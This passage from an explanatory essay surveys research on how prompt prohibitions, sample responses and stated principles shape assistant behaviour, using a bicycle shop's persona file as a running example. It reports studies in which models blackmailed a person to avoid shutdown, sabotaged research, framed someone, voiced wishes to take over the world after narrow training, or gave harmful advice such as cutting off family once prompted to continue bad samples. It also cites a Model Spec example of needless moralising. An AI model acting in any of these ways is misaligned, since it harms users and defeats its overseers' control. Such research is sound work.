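Within each family of models, the larger ones copied less. A trend line through the results reaches zero copying at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out a single model can move that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan advises against relying on it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the much larger models used in most commercial assistants.

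### How a prohibition competes with the word it forbids

*Prompts in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of prompts in software code, found that about 31% of them contained at least one instruction about what not to do. Such an instruction usually has to name what it forbids, which puts the unwanted words in the prompt.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, studied how instructions not to use a word fail in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model answered 2,500 prompts that each had an obvious one-word answer, such as a question about the capital of France. It answered each prompt with and without an instruction not to use that word. Rana calls the pull towards the word "semantic pressure" and measures it as the probability that the model's answer begins with the word without the instruction.

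With the prohibition in place, the model answered each prompt 16 times. The chance of a violation rose with the pressure, roughly as follows:

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × pressure))

The formula gives 5% at a pressure of 0 and 45% at a pressure of 1. The observed rates were 5% for pressures below 0.2 and 44% for pressures of 0.8 or more. The formula describes averages, and individual prompts varied widely around them.

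The prohibition still helped overall. In Rana's results, counting both successes and failures, it lowered the word's probability by about 0.56 on average when the pressure was 0.8 or more. When the pressure was below 0.2, the average probability hardly changed because there was little to suppress. Forbidding something a model rarely does therefore helps little, and it occasionally backfires.

### Suppression inside the model

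Each of the model's 28 layers has attention heads and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's information separately. Rana estimated the forbidden word's probability after every layer. The estimate stayed near zero until the last six layers, where it rose.

Among high-pressure prompts, the prohibition lowered the forbidden word's final probability from 0.93 to 0.22 when the model obeyed, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 when it failed. In the last layer, attention lowered the word's score and the feed-forward part raised it in both cases, but in failures attention lowered it by less (0.8, compared with 1.2 in successes) and the feed-forward part raised it by more (12.4, compared with 9.7).

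To check that the late layers mattered, Rana replaced their activations with those from a run without the prohibition. When the model had avoided the forbidden word, this raised the word's probability by up to 0.38, because it removed the suppression. When the model had used the word anyway, the replacement lowered its probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the prohibition had made the word more likely in those layers.

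The model attended more to the forbidden word (such as "Paris") than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this imbalance in attention can't be what causes failure.

Rana sorts the 624 prompts on which the model's most probable answer broke the rule by what the prohibition did to the word's probability.

| Effect of the prohibition | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Raised the probability ("priming") | 27% |
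| Lowered it by more than 0.1, but not enough ("override") | 40% |
| Lowered it by 0.1 or less, or left it unchanged | 33% |

Naming the forbidden word raised its probability in just over a quarter of failures and in 13% of the 1,876 successes. These cases make up about one prompt in six, and the model still obeyed in most of them. The popular idea that forbidding a word makes a model say it is therefore true only some of the time.

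The test is also unusually hard, because a question about France's capital has no good one-word answer if "Paris" is forbidden. A shop assistant can greet a customer in many ways without saying "Great question!" The results come from only one fairly small model.

### The white bear

People who try not to think of a white bear often think of it more easily. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested for a similar rebound in nine open models with up to 20 billion parameters. Their prompts named a topic, told the model not to mention a particular word, and then added up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word was most probable soon after the instruction, and the rebound was strongest when the added text was about the same topic.

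Mann and colleagues conclude that models become more likely to output a forbidden word, but they measured probabilities, not generated text. A word can become ten times more probable and still almost never appear. Their main comparison is with the same prompt after a long stretch of added text, and any word may become more probable soon after it appears in the input, whether or not "do not" came before it. Several of the models were base models without further tuning. GPT-OSS-20B, a newer reasoning model, showed little or no rebound.

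### Do newer models obey prohibitions?

Tests of what models write are more encouraging. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using five closely related ones. They used 194 Italian cards, listed the forbidden words in the prompt and also banned words with the same root. The table shows how many descriptions followed the rules.

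| Model | Forbidden words not mentioned | Forbidden words listed in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34% | 91% |
| GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning | 25% | 72% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with reasoning | Between 25% and 34% | 97% |

The low scores without a prohibition show that these words were natural to use, yet naming them still helped a great deal. When Candussio and colleagues instead weakened the forbidden ideas in Gemma's activations, without naming the words in the prompt, only about 56% of the descriptions followed the rules.

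Larger models did even better at avoiding a single word. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a secret word and told them to write a story without mentioning or hinting at it. None of the stories contained the word. Companies have since released stronger models, so a short list of banned phrases will probably work on most current commercial assistants.

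The idea behind the secret word was harder to keep out of the stories than the word itself. When the secret was "violin", one model wrote about an elegant stringed instrument. Holtzman and West had each model read two stories and pick the one written with a given secret. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

When told to avoid anything associated with the secret word, most models overcorrected. Claude Opus 4.6, told to hide "patience", wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at high speed. Its score on the matching test fell to 25%, because its stories now resembled the secret word less than unrelated stories did. An assistant told "don't be pushy" might stop recommending anything, even to customers who ask for advice. However, short jokes showed no trace of the secret word, and essays did for only one of the five models tested. Customer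 replies are also short and have a set subject, so the effect may be weaker in them.

### Is it better to say what to do instead?

Prompting guides often tell developers to replace "don't do X" with "do Y". Rana expects this to help when naming a word makes the model more likely to use it, but not when the model's tendency to use the word is simply too strong. Rana didn't test this.

Holtzman and West came closest to a test. They told models not to mention the secret and to focus on a different word. Readers then matched Llama 4 Maverick's stories to the real secret 51% of the time, down from 79%, and to the replacement word 71% of the time. Accuracy at identifying the real secret fell by 16 to 19 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the method didn't work on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Giving a model something else to focus on can therefore help, but these prompts still contained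 the prohibition, so the results don't show whether a positive instruction would work better alone.

A stronger argument for positive instructions, which doesn't depend on priming, is that they can prevent more unwanted behaviour. "Don't open with 'Great question!'" still allows "Thanks for asking!", while "start with the answer" rules out both. Some prohibitions, such as never mentioning goblins, have no obvious positive form, and developers can reasonably leave those as they are.

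The bicycle shop's revised instructions contain one instruction of each kind. "Answer the customer's question first" already keeps most needless apologies out of the opening, and "don't apologise otherwise" covers the rest of the reply. The prohibition is rarely needed while the file has no samples, because a tuned model is unlikely to apologise to someone who asks about Saturday hours. If the owner put the three complaints back, an apology would become more likely, and the prohibition would have to counteract that. Changing the samples would then work better than repeating the rule in capital letters.

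If a word must never appear, such as the name of a recalled brake, software can check each reply before sending it. Candussio and colleagues blocked the forbidden words while the model was writing, which raised Gemma's compliance from 91% to as much as 98.5%.

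## Can sample responses teach ethical behaviour, or only the cases they show?

All three of the bicycle shop's original samples admit a fault. The owner presumably wants an assistant that is honest about everything, including matters unrelated to brakes or tyres. Some early language-model assistants got their whole character from sample conversations, so people have long asked whether a model can draw that kind of broader lesson from a few replies.

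### An assistant made from 14 conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) got base models with up to 52 billion parameters to answer as an assistant by placing 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each user's message. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate. The researchers called the text the HHH prompt because they wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. Two of them had written it informally before the team built any tests.

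The assistant in the HHH prompt never refuses a dangerous request, resists manipulation or objects to bad behaviour, but models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour. This fits the inference account, in which samples make one kind of speaker more probable than others, because someone who is courteous and careful with facts in 14 conversations is unlikely to explain how to build a bomb in the fifteenth.

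To measure the effect, Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behaviour. They scored how strongly a model favoured each answer as

log [ P(answer | question) / P(answer) ]

This is the amount by which the question raises the answer's log-probability, and it makes the comparison fairer when one answer is much longer than the other. The prompt improved the models' choices, and with it larger models tended to do better than smaller ones, even on harmlessness.

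The researchers also had models continue 1,000 opening passages, half of them toxic. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt but seemed to write less with it. An automated detector scored the text, and such detectors have known biases. In about 6,000 comparisons by human raters, a prompt with only one conversation seemed to work less well than one with the full set.

The models scored best on honesty, which Askell and colleagues found ironic because the same models made things up in open conversation. Picking the honest answer from two is apparently easier than writing one. The general character of the HHH conversations carried over to new cases, but on TruthfulQA, a test designed so that larger models would do worse, examples from the test itself worked much better as a prompt.

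The researchers also worried that a model would copy an honest person's manner without being honest about itself, for instance by implying that it could book a flight. The bicycle shop has the same problem with the owner's note about the worn-out chain, which truthfully says "I measured it twice because I didn't believe it". The same sentence would be false if the assistant wrote it to another customer, because the assistant can't measure a chain.

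### Moving the prompt into the weights

The HHH prompt probably took up more than half of the models' context window, which held 8,192 tokens. Askell and colleagues removed this cost with context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as the original model behaves with it. Training reduces

loss = KL( P₀(text | prompt) ‖ P(text) )

where P₀ is the original model and P is the new one. KL, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they match. The text can come from any large general collection.

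Training directly on the 14 conversations would have a different effect from context distillation, which trains a model to respond as if it had just read them in its prompt. The researchers illustrate the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next. Training a model on the list doesn't make it immediately predict 64, though it does continue the sequence once a new text starts counting. A prompt gives the model the text that came just before, whereas ordinary training changes its predictions about text in general.

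The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests, and raters preferred the prompted version only about 53% of the time. But a developer can edit or delete a sample while it is in the prompt, not after its effect has been trained into the weights.

### From prompted base models to tuned models

Two years later, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) introduced URIAL, a method that aligned base models by putting the same few examples before every request. A reply, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), found that URIAL worked, but less well than training a model to follow instructions, and that adding more examples didn't reliably close the gap.

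Both papers are now mainly of historical interest, because most products use tuned models. Anthropic had already moved from prompting to training on human preferences in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). People chose the better answer from each pair, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its scores served as rewards in training. Models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than those trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

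The examples may have implied different things, which would explain why this result seems to contradict the 2021 one, in which helpful conversations also reduced harm. The HHH prompt showed a decent assistant doing harmless tasks. When people reward the more helpful answer to every request, including bad ones, the simplest lesson for a model to learn is to help with anything.

A tuned model already refuses to help build a bomb, so a shop's samples only need to adjust the values it learned in training. Tuning also makes the samples harder to evaluate, because when the shop's assistant behaves well in a new situation, the owner can't easily tell whether that came from the samples or from tuning.

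### Many principles fit the same answers

Suppose a configuration contains approved answers to *n* requests. A principle fits the configuration if it would have produced all *n* answers. Let *R* be the set of principles that fit, and let r(x) be the answer that principle *r* gives to request *x*. The samples settle a new request *x* only if

r(x) = s(x) for every *r* and *s* in *R*

If two principles in *R* give different answers, the samples provide no basis for choosing between them, so the model has to rely on its training, on other text in the prompt or on a preference for simple rules.

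In one such case, a customer bought a used bike from the bicycle shop, and the frame has cracked. According to its records, the shop bought the bike from Dana Reed of Mill Lane, who had crashed it, and the mechanic missed the damage. The customer asks what happened to the bike before the sale. At least three principles fit the shop's sample responses.

| Principle | Reply it leads to |
|---|---|
| Tell customers everything you know about a fault | "I'm sorry, we missed crash damage. Dana Reed of Mill Lane crashed the bike before she sold it to us." |
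| Tell customers what affects their own bike, and nothing that identifies anyone else | "I'm sorry, we missed crash damage. The last owner crashed the bike before we bought it." |
| Own up to the shop's mistakes | "I'm sorry, we didn't check the frame properly." |

The first reply exposes Dana Reed. The last reply is true but hides the crash, which the customer needs to know about before riding with any other part from that bike. As with the rules about apologies, more samples about squealing brakes wouldn't help, because none of them involve another customer.

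A tuned model would probably leave out the name, because its training covers privacy. For example, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, includes a commitment to safeguard people's privacy in their interactions with AI. But a general respect for privacy doesn't settle whether the model should mention the crash.

### What could the shop add to its file?

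The most obvious remedy is another sample:

> To a customer asking about the history of a used bike: "I'm sorry, we missed crash damage on the frame. I can't tell you who owned it, but they crashed it before we bought it. Please stop riding it, and we'll refund you today."

This rules out two of the three principles in the table, but it gives less guidance on the next conflict. Suppose one customer knocks over another's parked bike outside the shop, and the bike's owner wants that customer's name for an insurance claim. The new sample shows the assistant withholding a name, but in a case where nobody needed it.

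If a shop cares about *k* things, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict. Five concerns, such as honesty, privacy, safety, courtesy and cost, make 10 pairs, and ten concerns make 45. Even one sample response per pair wouldn't be enough, because the right answer depends on how much is at stake on each side.

A stated principle covers more cases than sample responses do. For example, "Be honest about faults, but don't share other customers' details" applies to names, addresses and purchases without a sample for each. However, "details" is vague. Dana Reed's crash is a detail about another customer, so a model that interpreted the principle strictly would hide it.

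Adding reasons resolves this: "People give us their details so that we can serve them, and customers need to know about damage to ride safely." Only the crash affects safety, so the assistant should mention it and leave out the name. The reasons don't decide how to handle the insurance claim, but they suggest that the assistant shouldn't simply hand over a name, and they allow it to pass the request to the owner.

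Finally, the sample itself can include the reasoning. The assistant could write, "I can't say who owned it, because that's private, but you need to know that they crashed it, because a crash can weaken a frame." But the model may also copy the habit of explaining, and users would find it tiresome if the assistant explained its ethics whenever they asked about opening hours.

### Claude's constitution

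Anthropic has compared several of these remedies in training. Its main statement of principle is a long document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes in detail Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) describes the previous constitution as focused on explicit principles and guardrails instead of judgement in particular situations. Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026) reports that, with the new version, Anthropic is moving away from training the model on a simple list of rules.

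In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe one way Anthropic combines the constitution with examples to make training data. They split the constitution into sections and had Claude invent a difficult request to suit each one. Claude then drafted an answer, reread it beside the relevant section and rewrote it to follow that section more closely. These examples are therefore based on a stated principle, which the bicycle shop's assistant would have to infer from its sample responses.

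### Demonstrations and reasons in training

Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions when researchers placed them in fictional dilemmas, and Kutasov and colleagues wanted to reduce this behaviour. In one scenario, a model reads a company's emails, discovers that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, and can blackmail him. The researchers averaged results from three such tests, covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

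The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. For a second set, they added an instruction to the system prompt while the model wrote its answers. The most effective instruction asked the model to think carefully about its role, admit uncertainty, act openly within established rules and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training, so only its effect on the answers remained.

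The assistant behaves well in both sets of examples. In one example without the instruction, it analyses its tasks and goals. In one with the instruction, it also explains that altering performance data would falsify records, and decides to raise its concerns through proper channels.

| Training data | Amount | Average rate of harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Assistant resists temptation | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
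| Assistant resists and reasons about its ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more transcripts | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Thousands of sample responses showing the correct decision in nearly the same situation as the test removed only about a third of the harmful actions. Responses that also gave ethical reasoning for the decision removed most of them. This reasoning was in the visible answer, since the models' private thinking was switched off.

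The advice transcripts give stronger evidence of generalisation. In them, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the assistant only gives advice in a chat. Training on these conversations still improved the model's own conduct when it acted alone with tools. The improvement matched that from the temptation transcripts, with about a 28th of the data. The model also did better than the other models on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

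The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the last step, where Claude revised its advice to match the constitution, the rate of harmful action rose to 19%. The unrevised answers were also advice about ethical dilemmas, so the subject alone wasn't enough to produce the lower rate.

These experiments don't cleanly isolate the effect of reasons. The instruction that produced the ethical reasoning also asked for openness and deference to people, and the answers written with it may have differed in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that principles can be more effective than demonstrations alone and that using both seems to work best. They don't claim to fully understand why, and they ran most of the experiments on Anthropic's smaller models.

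### A narrow fix and a broad one

Good behaviour on a test can hide the problem described in the table of principles. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those dilemmas, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic trained with the broader methods. Kutasov and colleagues consider such narrow training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without removing much of it.

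The researchers also tried teaching principles without sample conversations about the dilemmas. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, then gave it ordinary chat training. With a large, well-constructed set, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. A story can include a character's reasons for acting, which a short reply to a customer rarely does. The researchers are unsure whether including these reasons matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AI would have worked.

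Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research in a fictional scenario when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers think that the model then relied less on the character Anthropic had trained and more on what it had read about AI, including science fiction. This is relevant to persona files because many companies give their assistant its own name. The test used an extreme scenario and an older model, so it doesn't show that renaming a shop's AI assistant is dangerous, but a new name may affect the assistant's behaviour.

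### Do these results apply to prompts?

Kutasov and colleagues changed the model's weights, which a configuration file doesn't do. Bigelow and colleagues found that samples in a prompt can shift a tuned model's answers on moral matters. They tested personas such as moral nihilism, but their experiments used "Yes" and "No" answers without reasons.

The inference account suggests why reasons could help in a prompt too. Suppose a sample shows an assistant declining to change a sales record. A principled assistant would decline, but so would one that was only afraid of getting caught. To use invented numbers, suppose the principled assistant would give a bare refusal with probability 0.9 and the fearful one with probability 0.8. If the two start at even odds, seeing the refusal raises the probability of the principled assistant only to 53%. If the sample also says that a false record would cheat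 the customer, and the probabilities of that response are 0.6 and 0.1, the principled assistant's probability rises to 86%.

A stated reason can therefore provide evidence that is missing from the decision alone. If models update in roughly this way, this would hold for samples in a prompt as well as in training. But this is only an argument by analogy, and we can't infer much from the size of the improvement in Anthropic's experiments about what one extra sentence in SOUL.md would achieve.

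The experiments suggest a practical way to write samples. The shop could give a model its principles and reasons, have it answer some difficult requests, then have the owner correct the best answers and use them as samples. Anthropic deleted the instructions before training because it wanted the model to behave that way without them, but the shop can keep both the instructions and the samples.

### What examples do in OpenAI's Model Spec

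OpenAI's approach puts more weight on explicit rules. The 2025 Model Spec assigns each rule or instruction one of five levels of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. From highest to lowest, the levels are root rules, such as those against serious harm; OpenAI rules that can vary between products; developers' instructions; users' instructions; and guidelines. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing by default.

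OpenAI says its overall goals are too broad to determine what a model should do when those goals conflict. It adds specific default instructions for this reason, and because they show how to balance goals whose relative importance is hard to put into words. This supports using examples, although many of the defaults are themselves written as rules.

The Spec also has sample responses, which according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) are usually a good and a bad answer to a hard request near the edge of what is acceptable. In one example, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer provides a plan, while the bad one tells the user to address the ethical concerns first. A model told only to "be ethical" might well give the bad answer, so the pair shows that being ethical doesn't require a lecture here.

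OpenAI keeps these examples few and simple so that the conflict is clear. Their secondary purpose is to show tone and style, which are hard to describe. Judged by how clearly they show a conflict, the bicycle shop's original samples are poor choices for teaching ethics, since any decent shop would apologise for leaving grease on a brake disc. The question about Dana Reed's bike is much closer to what OpenAI looks for.

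The levels of authority also affect what a developer's samples can change. OpenAI lets context alone override guidelines, which cover matters such as tone, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to permit swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity are higher-level defaults that only an explicit instruction can override. A few sample replies without an instruction look more like context. If models behave as OpenAI intends, such samples should readily make an assistant blunter but not less truthful.

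### The October 2026 revision

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. The bicycle shop has the same problem on a much smaller scale.

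OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec added guidance on interpreting context, supporting people's ability to make their own choices, and following social norms. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also removed most of the detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the new Spec and is trying new training methods to teach them the five core values.

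One passage shows how the Spec combines a principle, a reason and an example. OpenAI doesn't want a model to follow instructions only literally, because it would then fail in cases that people hadn't foreseen. It also doesn't want the model to privately decide what someone really wants, because that would take the decision away from them. For example, if a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can point this out, but the user decides whether to send it.

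Mowshowitz's main new criticism in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, which several considerations all support, so they don't teach what to do in difficult cases. Every plausible principle gives the same answer to such a request, so the example doesn't rule any of them out.

Mowshowitz also objects to the loss of guidance about kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which OpenAI treated as style. The disagreement matters for anyone writing a persona file, because instructions about tone can also affect ethical behaviour. "Be warm" might affect only an assistant's greetings, or it might affect how the assistant treats a customer who can't afford a repair. Mowshowitz sees Anthropic's constitution as more concerned with character and virtue, and the Spec as a set of principles for action.

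### What examples do better than principles

A principle is only as clear as its words. OpenAI calls "be honest" a good value but an incomplete guide to decisions. Honesty can conflict with warmth, for instance, and the Spec resolves this by asking the model to be polite but to stop short of white lies. Even that leaves some doubt about where politeness ends. Suppose a customer has spent a month repainting an old bike, badly, and asks the shop's assistant what it thinks of the photo. A sample can settle how honest the owner wants it to be:

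> "You've put a lot of work into that. The paint has run near the pedals, and you can sand that out before the next coat."

The reply mentions one fault the customer can fix, without calling the paintwork beautiful or bad. The owner could describe this in an instruction, but would probably need more words and might leave out the order of the two points.

Examples also expose disagreements, since everyone at a company may support "honesty" while meaning different things by it. OpenAI reports that its staff often reach real agreement once they write down a trade-off precisely enough to argue about it. It compares the Spec to a written constitution supported by case law, where rulings on particular cases show what the principles require. A shop's owner and mechanic could discuss the repainted bike in the same way, and might find that they disagree about whether to praise it.

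Sample responses also make a standard easier to check. Testing a model for "care", for example, requires first deciding what a caring answer looks like. OpenAI wants its rules to be specific enough that one person can answer a realistic request and another can recognise whether the answer complies. It has published a set of test scenarios covering as many of the statements in its Model Spec as possible. An earlier set, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), contained both typical and more complex requests, written by models and reviewed by experts.

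Passing them doesn't prove that the model has learned the right principle. OpenAI notes that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The bicycle shop therefore has to choose how to use a case as informative as Dana Reed's bike. It can include the case as a sample to teach the assistant to protect another customer's name while disclosing the crash, or leave it out of the file and use it to test whether the assistant would do so from the principle and its reasons alone.

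## Can shaping behaviour in one place change it in unrelated places?

The 14 conversations in the HHH prompt improved models' behaviour on subjects the conversations never mentioned. The effects of bad samples can spread in the same way. If a model infers a whole character from a few sample replies, reckless samples about money may lead it to give reckless answers about health or friendship.

Researchers first saw this in training, when Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code and the models went on to express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This is emergent misalignment, bad behaviour on unrelated requests after a model has seen bad behaviour in one narrow area. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the broad misalignment disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material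 for a security course.

Marks and colleagues explain such differences by what the code implies about its author. Someone who puts security holes into code for no reason may well be malicious, but someone who does it on request is only following instructions. The inference doesn't have to involve harm. Training a model to use archaic bird names can lead it to state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* treats emergent misalignment as one case of this wider tendency, and warns that filtering out suspicious training data may not prevent it.

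### Harmless facts that add up to a harmful persona

A prompt can have a similar effect without any training. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, gave models harmless questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music. No single answer identified him. With about six answers in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B began to switch to Hitler's identity, and the switch followed the same S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues found.

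The model's answers to other questions got worse too. Its average alignment score fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100 on 38 varied questions, and from 92 to 53 on the five questions the researchers mainly used. GPT-4.1 took on the identity about 90% of the time, but its alignment fell less.

The method failed with lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, even with 90 examples in the prompt. Berczi and colleagues suggest the examples have to point to a coherent character that the model already knows well. They call the effect largely role-play, because the models often recognise that the user wants them to play a character. Their early experiments suggest that models adopt a persona more fully when it comes from training.

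The format of the examples could limit the effect. After the researchers put tags around the Hitler facts and mixed in untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant, the persona appeared mainly when the new question also had tags.

### Samples to continue and documents to consult

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether bad text in a model's context has a different effect when it is presented as a way to answer. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of harmful advice, about either risky investments or extreme sports, in two ways. In one, each piece was an assistant's reply to a user's question, and the prompt ended with an empty slot for the next reply. In the other, the same advice appeared word for word as excerpts from documents, without the users' questions.

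The model then answered 64 questions, most on other subjects. The researchers repeated this with ten separate sets of eight answers, which gave 640 responses for each subject and format. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every response from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. A response counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

With the financial advice, 30.6% of responses were misaligned when the model saw it as sample replies and 0.6% when it saw documents, a difference of 30.0 percentage points. With the sports advice, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%, a difference of 31.6 points when calculated before rounding. All ten sets showed a gap for both subjects, ranging from 11 to 44 points.

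In one case, a user felt isolated after moving abroad. Given the harmful sample replies, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. When the same advice was presented as documents instead, it suggested learning some basic phrases and building a community.

People checked 320 of the responses without knowing which format had produced each one, and found nearly the same gap. They also found that the model judge had missed about 15% of the misaligned responses, so the true rates may be slightly higher.

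### What makes a model carry on?

The two formats differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues varied one difference at a time. The table shows the results for one set of eight financial answers.

| How the prompt presented the answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Sample replies, with a slot for the next one | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
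| Questions and answers labelled as case reports | 0.8% |
| A log of the assistant's earlier replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with a request to continue its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue their style | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect by itself, and presenting the replies as the assistant's own made little difference. The large effects came when the prompt cued the model to continue in the same way, with either an empty slot or an explicit request. Liu and colleagues call this continuation framing. With an explicit request, even documents worked as samples.

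When the documents contained safe advice of the same length, asking the model to continue their style produced no misaligned responses. A description of a misaligned persona without any samples produced 68.8% misaligned responses in one financial test, so a general instruction can cause the same spread.

A small amount of harmful text was enough to cause misaligned responses. In a test with a single collection of financial answers, two samples produced about as many misaligned responses as eight, roughly 40%. With 64 samples the rate was 8%, partly because the model refused more often. Samples that stated common false beliefs but weren't dangerous also led to misaligned responses, about 16% of the time.

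Instruction following could explain part of this more simply. When asked to continue a text, a model that follows instructions well will give bad answers if the text is bad and good answers if it is good, without inferring anything about character. Liu and colleagues accept that their results fit this explanation too. It is less convincing for the plain samples, which came with no request to continue them, although an empty slot could act as an implied request.

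### Which models showed the effect?

| Model | Subject of the samples | Misaligned after samples | Misaligned after documents | Responses per format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 640 |
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 10.9% | 0% | 128 |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5% | 0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2% | 0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Finance | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
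| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.5 | Finance and false beliefs | 0% | 0% | 32 each |

The last row comes from a small first screening, which found no misaligned responses out of 32. The true rate could still be nearly 10%, so the screening rules out an effect as large as Gemini's but not one the size of Grok's. Several open Qwen and Mistral models also showed no consistent gap, even with 128 samples, and most of them refused or became incoherent.

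The source of the harmful answers also affected Grok 4.1's behaviour. Liu and colleagues placed the answers in a real conversation history, either as the assistant's earlier replies or as the output of a tool, and asked the model to continue the pattern. Gemini's responses were misaligned about half the time in both cases. When the answers appeared as earlier replies, Grok's responses were misaligned 35% of the time with the financial answers and 19% with the sports answers, but the rate was under 2% when the same text appeared as tool output.

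### What a careless sample could do in a configuration

A heading such as "Sample responses" encourages the model to continue what follows, which is what the bicycle shop wants. Presenting the samples as documents would stop them working as samples, so the shop has to protect itself by checking what they imply. Suppose the owner likes the brisk tone of an old reply that says "You don't need lights for a ten-minute ride". The model might pick up the tone, but it might also treat other safety questions lightly.

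It is still unclear how likely this is. Every sample in Liu and colleagues' harmful sets was bad, so the results don't show what one poor line among several good ones would do. Liu and colleagues also put the samples in the user's message, whereas samples in a configuration file have the developer's authority, which could make their effect stronger. In a related test, Gemini gave misaligned responses 40–56% of the time when prompts told it to continue harmful text. When a system message described the text as untrusted evidence, Gemini gave no misaligned responses in 105 for each attack and subject.

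That result can guide how a configuration presents text that isn't meant as a sample. If the shop includes old complaints or a supplier's emails as background, it should label them as information and keep them apart from the samples. A line such as "match the style of the text above" could lead the model to imitate all of it. Liu and colleagues give similar advice about the records of past work that developers sometimes feed back to agents. They add that labelling doesn't replace checking the content.

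*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that misalignment after training is predictable and doesn't work like a change of persona. The trained model's answers tended to be worse when the request was closer to the bad training data in the original model's activations. The average rank correlation between distance and "evilness" was −0.73. If that held for prompts, the shop could look for problems mainly in requests similar to its samples.

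*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* supports the persona account instead. It found that four unrelated subjects shared a structure in a model before any harmful training. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects also made the broad misalignment worse rather than diluting it.

Liu and colleagues' figures fit the persona account slightly better, at least for prompts. On the 35 questions with no connection to money, physical risk, health or crime, 28.6% of Gemini's responses were misaligned after the financial samples and 31.4% after the sports samples. On the other 29 questions, the rate works out at about 33% in both cases. Misalignment was only slightly less common on the unrelated questions, although sorting questions by topic is much cruder than measuring activations. The shop should therefore test requests unrelated to its samples.

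### OpenAI's goblins

A harmless habit can also spread, as OpenAI found when its models began to mention goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI noticed where the mentions were concentrated.

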